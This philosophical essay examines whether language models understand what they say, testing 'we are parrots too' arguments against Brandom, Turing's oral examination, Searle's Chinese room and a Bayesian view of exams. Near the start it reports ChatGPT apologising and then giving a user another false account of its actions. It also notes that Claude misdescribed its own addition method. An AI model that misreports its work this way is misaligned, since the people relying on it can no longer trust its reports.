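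Brandom has another requirement that is harder for a model to meet. He describes language as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which speakers keep score of one another's commitments. If the father says that the kettle is hot, he commits himself to that claim, and his daughter may ask how he knows, rely on what he said, and blame him if he was wrong. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that models only produce candidate moves in this game, and that people decide whether those moves count. When Guinzburg challenged ChatGPT, it used the words of someone who accepts responsibility, telling her that she was right to be frustrated and that it owed her "a full, honest response", but it then gave her another false account of what it had done.

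That was one conversation with a model from 2025, and people also apologise and carry on as before. Making responsibility a condition of understanding has a more general problem. A four-year-old who warns her brother that the kettle is hot clearly understands the warning, even though we would blame her parents if he got burned. Whether a speaker is held responsible also depends partly on other people. If courts and customers began to treat a model's statements as binding, its standing as a speaker would change even if the model itself stayed the same. It seems better to distinguish knowing what follows from a claim, which is an ability of the speaker, from being answerable for it.

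### The oral examination

Brandom's idea suggests testing a speaker's understanding by asking more questions. Alan Turing had proposed this long before, in reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered that we already use oral examinations to discover whether someone really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

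Turing imagined a machine defending a sonnet that began "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that people would take the phrase to mean a typical winter's day. Each question depends on the previous answer, so a candidate who had only memorised a lecture on the poem would soon struggle to answer.

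The result depends heavily on the examiner. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, borrows Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Judges who merely chat will often accept a chatbot as a person. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who talked for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a humanlike character. Such a short chat gives good evidence of a model's conversational manner but little evidence of what it understands.

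Asking for an explanation in one's own words is a better test of understanding for people than for models. A student who can reword a definition has usually understood it, because rewording is hard for someone who hasn't. Models reword things easily, as OLMo did when it turned "shy, redundant" into "timid, recursive". In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues gave an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme but then filled in a missing word in a poem with one that didn't rhyme. Explanations of one's own methods can also be unreliable, as Claude's was when it described how it did addition.

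The examiner should therefore ask candidates to apply what they have explained to a case they haven't met. Even then, a model's results need careful interpretation. Mitchell and Krakauer describe an early language model, BERT, that did nearly as well as people on a test of reasoning about arguments. Words such as "not" often indicated the correct answer, and when researchers removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing. Examinations work for people partly because a student can't remember millions of previous examinations and notice such patterns, and we can't assume that a model has the same limits.

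With these precautions, the leading models of 2026 do well. Besides proving new theorems, they can usually discuss a subject, respond to objections and handle changed examples. This shows that a model hasn't learned the subject parrot fashion, in Turing's sense. But it may still do worse on a task that a person would find no harder, because models can switch to a shortcut without warning. An examiner therefore needs to test a model more widely than a student before trusting it as much.

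Some people would say that understanding requires only the right behaviour. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, define functional understanding of a task as doing it at least as well as a human expert. They quote the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that if a Martian or a robot behaved in just the ways essential to a speaker of a language, we would have as much right to say it knows the language as we do with a person, however different its inner workings. Block's machine shows that this goes too far if it means inner workings never matter. But no real machine could store all the answers, so in practice a long and searching examination is also good evidence of how a machine works inside.

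### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle held that answering questions well, however fluently, isn't enough for understanding. In 1980 he imagined himself in a room with a rule book for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to put together answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argued that a computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, so running a program can't by itself give it understanding.

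A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and that the system of man, rules and paper might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. People disagree about whether this settles the question because they have different intuitions about whether a second understanding could exist in the man's head without his knowing.

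Goldstein and Stanovsky point out that Searle later described the room as an argument about consciousness as well as meaning. They define conscious understanding as doing a task well and also having subjective experience. Someone who requires this can accept every result about language models, including future ones, and still say that the models don't understand, unless there is also evidence that they are conscious. This position is coherent and may describe something we care about. But consciousness isn't sufficient for understanding, since the parrot is very probably conscious and still doesn't know what it is saying about the kettle.

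### The three speakers compared

On most of these accounts, the father differs from the parrot in what he could do next, not in what he was thinking as he spoke. He could point to the kettle, take back the warning, or explain why it matters. He still has these abilities when he speaks inattentively, and they are what we should look for in the model.

| What understanding requires | Father on autopilot | Parrot | Language model |
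|---|---|---|---|
| A link between words and things outside language | He can pick out the kettle | It reacts to a click, but can't use the words separately | Missing if it learned only from text, according to the octopus argument; images can supply some of it |
| Words that refer through their history and through deference | Yes | Only if the history of a word is sufficient | Yes, if it counts as part of the community of speakers |
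| A network of connections with words and objects | Dense | A single connection | Dense among words, thinner with objects |
| An intention to communicate | Usually, though habit sometimes takes over | None about the kettle | Disputed; training on goals produces something that does part of the same work |
| Taking part in a joint activity | He notices confusion and corrects himself | No | In part, but it checks and corrects too little |
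| Knowing what follows from the sentence | Yes | No | Largely yes |
| Being answerable for the sentence | Yes | No | Not at present, except through the people who deploy it |
| Passing an oral examination | Yes | No | Usually, for the leading models |
| Conscious experience as well as performance | Yes | Probably conscious, but fails on performance | No, if running a program is all there is to it, according to Searle |

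## Four arguments from the comparison, tested

People who say "we are parrots too" draw different conclusions from it. Some conclude only that recalling patterns doesn't stop a speaker from understanding. Others conclude that models understand, that understanding is only patterns, or that we should stop holding machines to a standard that people don't meet. These conclusions often appear in the same essay, but they need different premises, and some are much better supported than others.

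### The counterexample

1. People produce some of their speech by recalling patterns.
2. They understand what they are saying while they do so.
3. So a speaker can recall patterns and understand at the same time.

This is the most defensible reading of Altman's tweet. Hussain and colleagues make a similar argument about learning. If a simple predictive goal rules out thinking, perhaps people don't think either, since their brains may also learn by prediction. Gilestro applies the argument to the physical level. A brain only passes on electrical and chemical signals, so if "it only predicts tokens" proved that a model can't reason, the same kind of description would prove that a brain can't.

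The argument is valid. A critic who claims that nothing that recalls patterns understands is making a general claim, so one exception refutes it. But the exception has to involve recall and understanding at the same time. An air traffic controller who says "cleared for takeoff" qualifies, because she retrieves the phrase whole and knows exactly what it allows the pilot to do. Someone who recites a prayer one day and understands a tax form the next does not.

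"Recall" also has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. The controller example shows that verbatim retrieval is compatible with understanding, but answering a critic who objects to statistical generalisation requires a different example. For word order, one such example is a person who says "bishops and seamstresses" in that order because of tendencies picked up from other pairs. It is harder to show that people's whole command of language works this way, which usage-based linguists broadly accept and Bolhuis and colleagues deny. The argument is therefore safest when limited to stock phrases, where hardly anyone would dispute it.

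Even then, it only removes one reason for denying that models understand.

### The critic's retreat to "only recall"

A critic can accept all this and still claim that a system which only recalls patterns doesn't understand. The controller is not a counterexample, because she also knows about runways. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in 2025 that models "only manipulate the form of language", a line that *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) quotes and rejects.

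The retreat is legitimate, but the critic now has to show that models do nothing except recall patterns, not merely that they recall them. In *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of machine minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) complain that critics often skip this step, a mistake they call the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Likewise, a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars.

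They also consider a more careful version:

1. Language models predict text.
2. Text prediction fully explains everything they do.
3. So language models are just text predictors.

Cappelen and Dever object that "everything they do" either includes understanding questions, in which case the critic has conceded the point, or leaves it out, in which case the critic has assumed what needed proving. This overlooks that we can often describe what a system does in neutral terms. Anyone can write down ELIZA's replies without deciding whether it understood anything, trace each one to a short script, and conclude that nothing else was going on. That argument is fair, but nobody has done the same for a current language model.

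*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) explains when a mechanical explanation should replace a mental one. Accepting one must mean rejecting the other, and the mechanical one must be better. ELIZA's script meets both conditions, since it contains nothing that keeps track of fathers or feelings. "It predicts the next token" usually doesn't rule out a mental explanation, since a system might predict what comes after "2 + 2 =" by doing the arithmetic. The paper adds that this explanation is uninformative, because it fits whatever the model writes, right or wrong. If we say instead that a model can work out what other people believe, we can predict how it will do on new problems about beliefs, and find out if we were wrong.

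They accept that the critic is sometimes right. For example, a model's report that it is in pain is poor evidence that it is, because training on many descriptions of what experiences feel like plausibly explains why models can produce such descriptions.

If "only recall" means only stitching together observed strings, the evidence is now heavily against it. The features for Texas that helped Claude get from Dallas to Austin don't fit that description, and neither do the proofs of 2026. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tests a somewhat broader claim, that co-occurrence statistics and surface patterns ultimately explain everything a model does. It reports evidence, from tasks resembling invented languages, that models form abstractions based on meaning. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) points out that reasoning models, unlike parrots, gain information from their own output.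 For example, a model can write out the first half of a calculation and use it to do the second half. The paper also holds that models still do this differently from people.

*Large language models have learned to use language* has a weaker reply, a rhetorical question about whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are fools who can't tell competent language use from parroting. But Weizenbaum's secretary was no fool, and she wanted to be alone with ELIZA, his simple chatbot. The number of users shows that the output is useful and fluent, which most critics already accept.

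A critic can also use "recall" in its broadest sense and say that models only generalise statistically. This may well be true, but the critic then has to explain why a system that generalises well enough to prove new theorems doesn't understand them. The usual answer is that its words don't refer to anything, or that it isn't trying to communicate. Those are serious arguments, but neither depends on recall.

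### From shared recall to shared understanding

1. People produce speech by recalling patterns, and they understand what they say.
2. Models produce text by recalling patterns.
3. So models understand what they say.

This argument is invalid. Penguins are birds that swim, but salmon also swim and aren't birds. To make the argument valid, we would have to add the premise that anything that recalls patterns as people do also understands. The young woman in the 1968 case is a counterexample to that premise, because she recited proverbs and songs without any sign of understanding them.

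Few people would defend the argument if they saw it written out, but milder versions are easy to miss. Borchmann writes that critics who dismiss a model's speech as a mere application of learned patterns have missed the point, because using analogies is an essential part of linguistic competence. That may be so, but a system can have one essential part of the competence and lack the rest. Hussain and colleagues write that evidence of humanlike cognition in models is also evidence of cognition in general. That is true when the resemblance is in the thinking, but a resemblance in speech habits, or even in mistakes, may have another cause.

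We might instead treat the argument as an analogy, which can support a conclusion without being valid. If two things are alike in many relevant ways, they are probably alike in others. The 1968 case helps show which similarities are relevant, because the patient had a store of phrases like anyone else's, but it had apparently lost its connection with everything else she had once known. So to decide whether a model is more like her or more like her doctors, we should look at what its words are connected to and what it can do with those connections, which matter far more than how much it recalls.

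### Understanding as nothing but patterns

1. When people understand something, they are doing nothing more than using learned patterns.
2. Models also use learned patterns.
3. So models understand, in the only sense in which anyone does.

Skinner would have agreed with something like the first premise, and so might Chater, who thinks that people improvise each thought from earlier ones. Borchmann offers a recent version but stops short of the conclusion. He draws on the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak (1924–2016), who defined language as the totality of what people say and write and thought that frequency of use was the main force shaping it. In this view, grammatical rules are just very frequent patterns and exceptions are rare ones. Borchmann argues that a model can use the word "justice" correctly if it has mastered the relations between "justice", "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands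 of other words. Whether that amounts to humanlike understanding is "irrelevant", he writes, since nobody demands that a calculator understand what 1 + 2 really means.

He supports this with Mańczak's principle that synthesis validates analysis. Chemists know that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen because they can make it from those elements. They would dismiss a layman who insisted that it also contained a third and fourth element. According to Mańczak, linguists spent decades positing hidden structures without building a working grammar of a real language. Developers have now built systems that produce fluent language from statistical patterns in text, so Borchmann concludes that the hidden structures were unnecessary.

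The success of language models shows that learning from text is enough to produce fluent text. It doesn't show that people produce theirs the same way, or that nothing else happens when a person understands. A chemist can make vanillin, the main flavour in vanilla, from a by-product of wood pulp, but that doesn't tell us how an orchid makes it.

Deflationary explanations can be very successful. When scientists discovered that lightning is an electrical discharge, they explained it without denying that it was real. One reason we accept the explanation is that it preserves the distinctions people already made, such as the one between lightning and the glow of a distant fire, and shows what they consist in. An explanation of understanding should do the same for the difference between a child who has memorised "seven eights are fifty-six" and one who can work it out, and for the difference between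 the father in the kitchen and his parrot.

Both children, the father and the parrot all use learned patterns, so we can't tell them apart by that description. If the first premise means only that, the argument is no longer about the same subject, because a word we use to tell some speakers from others now applies to all of them.

A defender could propose, more specifically, that understanding consists in having patterns rich enough to apply to new cases, support inferences and let a speaker notice mistakes. This definition separates the father from the parrot, and it might be right. But the second premise then becomes the claim that models have such patterns, which we can check only by testing them and looking inside. The evidence is often favourable, but it comes from experiments on models, not from the observation that people use patterns too.

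Borchmann's calculator argument has a similar problem. We rely on calculators without asking whether they understand, which shows that a machine can be useful without understanding. It gives us no reason to think that the question of whether a machine understands has no answer. Mańczak was less dismissive of meaning than this argument suggests. He compared a language to a mathematical system, in which most statements follow from others but a few have to be axioms. He thought that most words can be defined by other words, but that the meanings of some must be taken as self-evident. That leaves open how a speaker comes to know what those words mean. Bender and Koller asked the same question about systems trained only on text.

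A gloomier version of the argument keeps the first premise but concludes that nobody really understands anything. It is hard to see what anyone would gain by talking this way. A driving examiner would still need to tell candidates who grasp what a red light is for from those who have only memorised the handbook, and would need another word for the difference.

### Whether the comparison devalues people

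In her lecture on dehumanisation, Bender raises a different kind of objection. She cites Alexis Baria and Keith Cross, who wrote in 2021 that comparing brains with computers grants the mind "less complexity than is owed" and the computer too much wisdom. She also quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who warned in 1985 that people who talk about machines as if they were human end up talking about humans as if they were machines. He had been reading about computer-assisted teaching and thought the writers saw pupils as Pavlov's dogs.

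Bender's most specific example is a 2021 argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, then at Google. He answered the objection that models lack senses by pointing to Helen Keller and other people who formed rich concepts without sight or hearing. Bender replies that this likens blind and deafblind people, because of their disability, to something that is plainly not human.

A claim about mechanism doesn't have to rank people, though. A cardiologist who calls the heart a pump isn't insulting anyone, and neither is a linguist who finds that a third of our words belong to stock phrases. People's rights have never depended on composing each sentence afresh. The woman in the 1968 case composed no sentences for nine years, and her doctors had the same duties to her as to any other patient. Agüera y Arcas's example can also be read as just a counterexample. If Keller understood the world without sight or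 hearing, those senses aren't necessary for understanding, and this can be true even if she resembles a model in no other way.

The objection does have force against some versions of "so r u". Bender defines dehumanisation as failing to perceive another human as fully human, or acting or speaking in ways that express this, and she counts having an inner life and a point of view as part of being fully human. In the 2021 definition, a stochastic parrot has no communicative intent. Anyone who seriously applies that whole definition to people denies that they ever mean anything, which is insulting as well as false. The objection doesn't apply to the weaker claim that people reuse phrases, because people can reuse phrases and still mean what they say.

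The charge of pattern recall is more worrying when it is made against particular people. Stroke patients who echo, children who speak in borrowed phrases and learners who rely on a few memorised sentences may all understand much more than their speech suggests. Jefferson's contempt for Wheatley's poems is the extreme case. Bender and Gilestro both worry about the habit of dismissing someone's words because of the category they belong to, though they disagree about nearly everything else.

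### The demand for equal standards

1. We should judge people and machines by the same standard.
2. We accept that people understand a subject if they do well enough on certain tests, even though they rely on recall and make silly mistakes.
3. Some models do equally well on those tests.
4. So we should accept that those models understand the subject too.

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a bias that explains why critics might resist this. People with this bias, which he calls "anthropofabulation", define a mental ability by its human version and then exaggerate how well humans do. Psychologists used to show it when they compared children with chimpanzees. They tested children on a parent's lap and chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with a stranger, and attributed the difference in results to intelligence. The bias makes such a difference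 in conditions easy to overlook, because we like to think that our own abilities don't depend on that kind of support.

Buckner was writing about networks that recognise pictures and play games, and he deliberately left language for later. He discusses the complaint that these networks need millions of examples, whereas a baby can learn about a toy from one encounter. He answers that we undercount the baby's examples. People take in roughly 10 to 12 distinct images a second, so ten minutes with a toy provides 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, so the baby may have had tens of thousands of examples.

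This works less well for words. A ten-year-old would have to replay every word they had ever heard at least 100,000 times to match the amount of text Meta used to train Llama 3, so the comparison may still point to a real difference even though it is unfair.

Buckner is also suspicious of the words "real" and "genuine". Some critics of neural networks have said that a system doesn't really learn something unless it can formally demonstrate what it has learned. Buckner points out that children don't really learn to walk by that standard.

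Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, identify two more specific mistakes. One, "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability, when something else may have caused the failure. For example, researchers found that people were better than models at matching verbs with their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen then noticed that the people, unlike the models, had received instructions, practice and feedback. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

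The other mistake is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model's method can't be general if it differs from ours. Claude's way of adding 36 and 59 is nothing like the method taught in school, but Millière and Rathkopf would say it is still general if it works for any two numbers. A table of memorised sums would not be general, because it would fail on any sum it didn't contain. Millière and Rathkopf accept that we have to begin with human abilities, since we know of no other users of language, but they treat those abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as a requirement for every mind.

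Hussain and colleagues demand the same consistency. They use "Justaism" (pronounced "just-a-ism") to mean dismissing models as "just" something. Besides "just a next-token predictor", they discuss "just a machine", which in its strongest form defines thinking as something only humans can do. They concede that this position is logically sound but find it unproductive, as it would have been to rule out research on animal emotions by defining emotion as exclusively human.

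### The mimicry trap

Gilestro, a neurobiologist who studies insects, gives the demand its most combative form. Someone falls into what he calls the mimicry trap if they

1. are committed in advance to the view that a certain kind of being can't have some ability,
2. see it do things that would count as evidence of that ability in anyone else, and
3. reclassify the evidence as imitation, so that the original view survives.

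Each step can be reasonable by itself, but the reasoning becomes a trap when no evidence could change the person's mind. Gilestro offers seven warning signs, such as shifting the criteria once a machine has met them, or counting training against a machine but not schooling against a person.

One of Gilestro's examples is a 2025 study by Edoardo Loru and colleagues, which compared how well six models and ordinary people judged the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time, while the people did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues nevertheless described the models as producing an illusion of knowledge, and the people as using different and less consistent indicators. Gilestro is right that this is lopsided. It may still be reasonable to ask how the models did it, since they could have read a great deal about each outlet's reputation, but we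 would call a person who had read the same things well informed.

Gilestro proposes a "concession test" to separate stubborn critics from reasonable ones. The critic must say now what a model would have to do to change their mind. It must be something that one could check, and that would also count as evidence in a person or an animal.

Bender and Koller do better on this test than one might expect. They allow that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its training included something outside language. Anybody can check whether a system meets that condition, and it applies to children too. But they don't name any behaviour that would change their minds about a system trained on text alone, and Gilestro would count that against them. They could reply that behaviour is the wrong place to look, just as a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery because of where it came from. Whether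 understanding also depends on its origin is a fair philosophical question, and calling the critics' position a trap doesn't answer it.

### Why equal standards can give unequal verdicts

The fourth step of the argument for equal standards doesn't follow from the third, because the same score isn't always equally strong evidence of understanding. A pass is weaker evidence the more often candidates who don't understand would also pass.

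Suppose we examine people and models on how tides work. Before the exam we have no idea whether a given candidate understands tides, so we put the odds at even. Of those who do understand, 95% would pass. Of the people who don't, 10% would pass anyway, by luck or by cramming. Of the models that don't, 80% would pass, because they have seen thousands of similar exams. All these figures are invented. With even odds, the calculation is

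confidence after a pass = pass rate of those who understand ÷ (pass rate of those who understand + pass rate of those who don't)

For 100 candidates of each sort, it works out as follows:

| Candidates | Understand and pass | Don't understand but pass | Confidence that a candidate who passed understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 95 ÷ 105 = 90% |
| Models | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 95 ÷ 175 = 54% |

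The examiner gave people and models the same questions, set the same pass mark, and drew conclusions by the same rule. Yet a pass makes it very likely that a person understands tides, while leaving us almost as unsure about a model as we were before. This isn't unfair to the model, because the difference arises from how poorly the exam distinguishes models that understand tides from models that don't.

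*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think real exams may have this problem. Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define the form wrongly and write wrong haikus, so one or two questions will expose the mistake. An exam can therefore use a small set of questions that only a person who understands the concept is likely to get right. If a model can misunderstand in ways no person would, it can get all of these right and still be wrong elsewhere.

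Seven models, tested on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, gave a correct definition 94% of the time. But when asked to produce or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the time. When asked whether something was an example, they were wrong in a little over a quarter of cases, while guessing would be wrong in half. A correct definition was therefore weak evidence that a model could use the concept.

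The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The study also assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, which Buckner would surely want to check. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it, but still fail to spot an example. If 30% of people who don't understand a concept could define it, the 90% in the table would fall to 76%.

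Two papers on psychological testing reach a similar conclusion about tests in general. *Position* (2025) argues that a model will get a score on a test calibrated on, say, English-speaking adults, but nobody knows what that score means. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns of "measurement phantoms", regularities in a model's language that researchers mistake for psychological traits.

The same reasoning can work in a model's favour. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss the failure of some models to count the letter *r* in "strawberry". The model receives the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of the models that can count would fail this question for that reason, along with 90% of those that can't count. Then a failure lowers our confidence that a model can count from 50% to 36% (50 ÷ 140).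 If only 5% of people who can count would fail, and 90% of those who can't, the same mistake would lower our confidence in a person from 50% to about 5% (5 ÷ 95). A mistake can therefore be much weaker evidence of inability in a model than in a person.

The same calculation applies to Gilestro's complaint about hidden essences. Suppose a critic says that a model might do everything a person who understands can do, have the same kind of inner workings, and still lack "real" understanding. Models without it would then pass every test as often as models with it, so our confidence after any pass would be 95 ÷ 190, the same 50% we started with. As Gilestro says, no evidence could detect what this critic describes. A critic who thinks that models pass by exploiting clues has a much stronger position, because we can test that claim by removing the clues.

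Gilestro also asks us to imagine finding one of today's models on an alien probe, with no record of how it was made. He suspects that many people would give it more credit than they give the same model now. They might, and some of that would be sensible, because we know that the real model has read our exam papers and would have no reason to think the alien one had. Gilestro accepts that a system's history is evidence, but asks how much weight it should have once there is plenty of other evidence. In the calculation, history affects both the odds we start with and the number of candidates we expect to pass without understanding. Somebody who starts with a one-in-ten chance that a model understands, instead of even odds, would end at 12% after it passes the tides exam. If a better exam let through only 10% of the models that don't understand, the same sceptic would end at 51%.

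So a fair exam for a model should be as hard for it to pass without understanding as our exams are for us. If a model passes such exams, we should conclude that it understands, as we would with a person, and anyone who doesn't should give a reason.

### Two fuller defences of machine understanding

None of the arguments above gets from human recall to machine understanding, but some people defend machine understanding without relying on recall at all. Cappelen and Dever do it with what they call the Hog Argument, because they want to go the whole hog:

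1. We can observe that ChatGPT understands questions, answers them, makes suggestions and corrects its mistakes.
2. These abilities bring others with them. Anything that reliably answers questions on a subject knows things about it, and anything that knows things has beliefs. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals.
3. So ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

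Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their argument, partly because they doubt that the word picks out any single thing. They also insist that they aren't relying on a theory of mind. We work out that other people have minds by watching and talking to them, without examining their neurons, and they see no reason to proceed differently with a chatbot. They don't think a chatbot's blunders show that it lacks a mind, either. They imagine aliens with perfect memories who wrongly conclude that humans have no minds because humans can't recall what happened 742 days ago.

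The argument depends mostly on its first premise. A calculator also answers questions in an undemanding sense, and nobody infers that it has beliefs. The chain needs ChatGPT to answer questions in the full sense, which the critic disputes. Cappelen and Dever reply that we simply see that ChatGPT answers us. But ELIZA's users thought they could see that it understood them, so we have to check whether observation is as good a guide to machines as it is to people. That check is more likely to support Cappelen and Dever in 2026 than it would have been when ELIZA was new, especially if the conversation is searching.

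The connections in their second premise can also be used to argue in the opposite direction. Cappelen and Dever start from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions and infer that it has intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye start from the claim that models have no intentions and infer that their outputs are meaningless, and that the models therefore never really answer anything. Both pairs could accept the same links between answering and intending, so the links can't settle which inference to draw. That depends on whether we are surer that models answer questions or that they lack intentions.

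In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, the blogger Andy Masley (2026) argues that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. Where they do, he argues, they need only access consciousness, which means that information is available to many parts of a mind at once. A machine could have this without phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience. Masley argues that current models can reproduce access consciousness, but he doesn't claim that they have experiences or can do all the thinking people can.

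He blames much of the resistance on "folk-Cartesianism", the belief that a mind's abilities come as a single package, held together by an inner observer. Evidence from brain damage supports him. Patients have lost grammar and kept arithmetic, or lost nearly all understanding and kept their songs, so at least some abilities that go together in people can exist separately. But this makes the Hog Argument harder to use, because finding one of these abilities in a machine is then weaker evidence that it has the others. Cappelen and Dever can answer that knowledge and belief are more tightly linked than grammar and arithmetic, but they would have to show this for each link in the chain.

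Masley also thinks the choice of word matters, because people who say that AI can't really think tend to infer that it will never discover anything new, or that it can't plan and so can't be dangerous. He proposes judging humanlike language by what it leads people to expect. Saying or denying that a machine understands is equally misleading if it makes listeners overestimate or underestimate what the machine can do. Nobody objects when we say that a forklift lifts a pallet, though only people and animals used to lift things.

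This is a sensible rule for choosing words, and the proofs of 2026 show what people can miss if they take "it can't think" too literally. But lifting is a special case, because if the pallet has gone up, the forklift has lifted it, however the machinery works. With understanding, the method matters as well as the result, as Block's machine shows. Someone who hears that a model understands tides will expect it to cope with a question about tides on a planet with two moons, which is reasonable only if the model got its earlier answers by a method that also works on new questions.
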